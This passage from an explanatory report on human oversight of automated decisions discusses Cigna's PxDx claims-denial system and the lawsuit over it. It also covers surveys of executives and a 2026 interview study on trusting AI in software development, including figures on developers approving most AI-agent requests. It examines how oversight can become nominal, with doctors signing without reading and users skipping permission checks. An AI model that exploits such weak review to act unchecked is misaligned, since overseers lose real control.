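The rules also helped the company's budget. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having previously paid for every such test without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Muney, a former paediatrician, said the system was meant to prevent unneeded or even harmful care. Medical expertise can help a company save money or protect patients, so an organisation that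 says experts designed its system should also say what it asked them to achieve.

Cigna says PxDx is only code-matching software. If so, the case is not strictly one of AI oversight, but it is still relevant because a doctor can sign a batch of recommendations without reading them, whether they come from a lookup table or a language model.

### What the courts have decided so far

Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to support it (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He let some of the plaintiffs continue with two other claims, for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (here, the duty to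 act in the members' interest). He did so because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

Under the ruling, Cigna may have been entitled to refuse a claim and still have broken a promise about how it would decide claims. An organisation that tells people a professional will assess their case may therefore have to show that one did, even if the result would have been the same without that assessment.

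The case is still in progress, and neither side has yet had to prove at trial how much attention the doctors gave each claim. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers were questioning witnesses. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent other policyholders, and the court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

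### What organisations say they do

Surveys and interviews can reach many more organisations than detailed records can, but they collect beliefs and descriptions of practice. In spring 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG received 1,221 responses to a global survey of executives about how far their organisations address responsible AI. Executives are more likely to know whether their company has a policy on human review than how long each review takes.

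For MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), the same project asked a panel of experts whether human oversight can replace explainability. The Cigna case tests the reverse idea, that explainability can replace oversight. The reason for a PxDx denial was that the diagnosis code was not on the list for that procedure. Anyone could have understood that reason, but it did not show whether the patient needed the test.

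*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations decide how far to trust AI in software development. One interviewee called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generated 22% of the production code. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it.

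The right form of oversight also depends on how serious a failure would be. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that his team aims for a failure rate of one per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. The assurance has to come largely from how engineers design and limit the system, because ordinary road testing and a person watching the outputs cannot provide it. Bosch and colleagues therefore propose that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its safeguards, and they reject the idea that every organisation should follow the same steps towards more autonomy. They have not yet tested whether organisations that follow this advice have fewer failures.

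The researchers recruited interviewees largely through their professional networks and recommendations from earlier participants, so the answers do not indicate how common any practice is. The answers also describe what senior people think happens. The practitioner's claim of "constant validation" is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's records, in which users approve 97% of requests and start a quarter of sessions without permission checks. The records cover different people using different tools, so he may be right about his own team. He could check how often its developers reject something and how long they take to approve.

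According to the plaintiffs, Cigna told members that doctors would decide whether care was medically necessary. Its internal scorecards, however, tracked how many cases each doctor cleared. An executive who had seen the doctors' signatures but not the scorecards could honestly have answered "yes" to a survey asking whether a qualified person reviews every denial.
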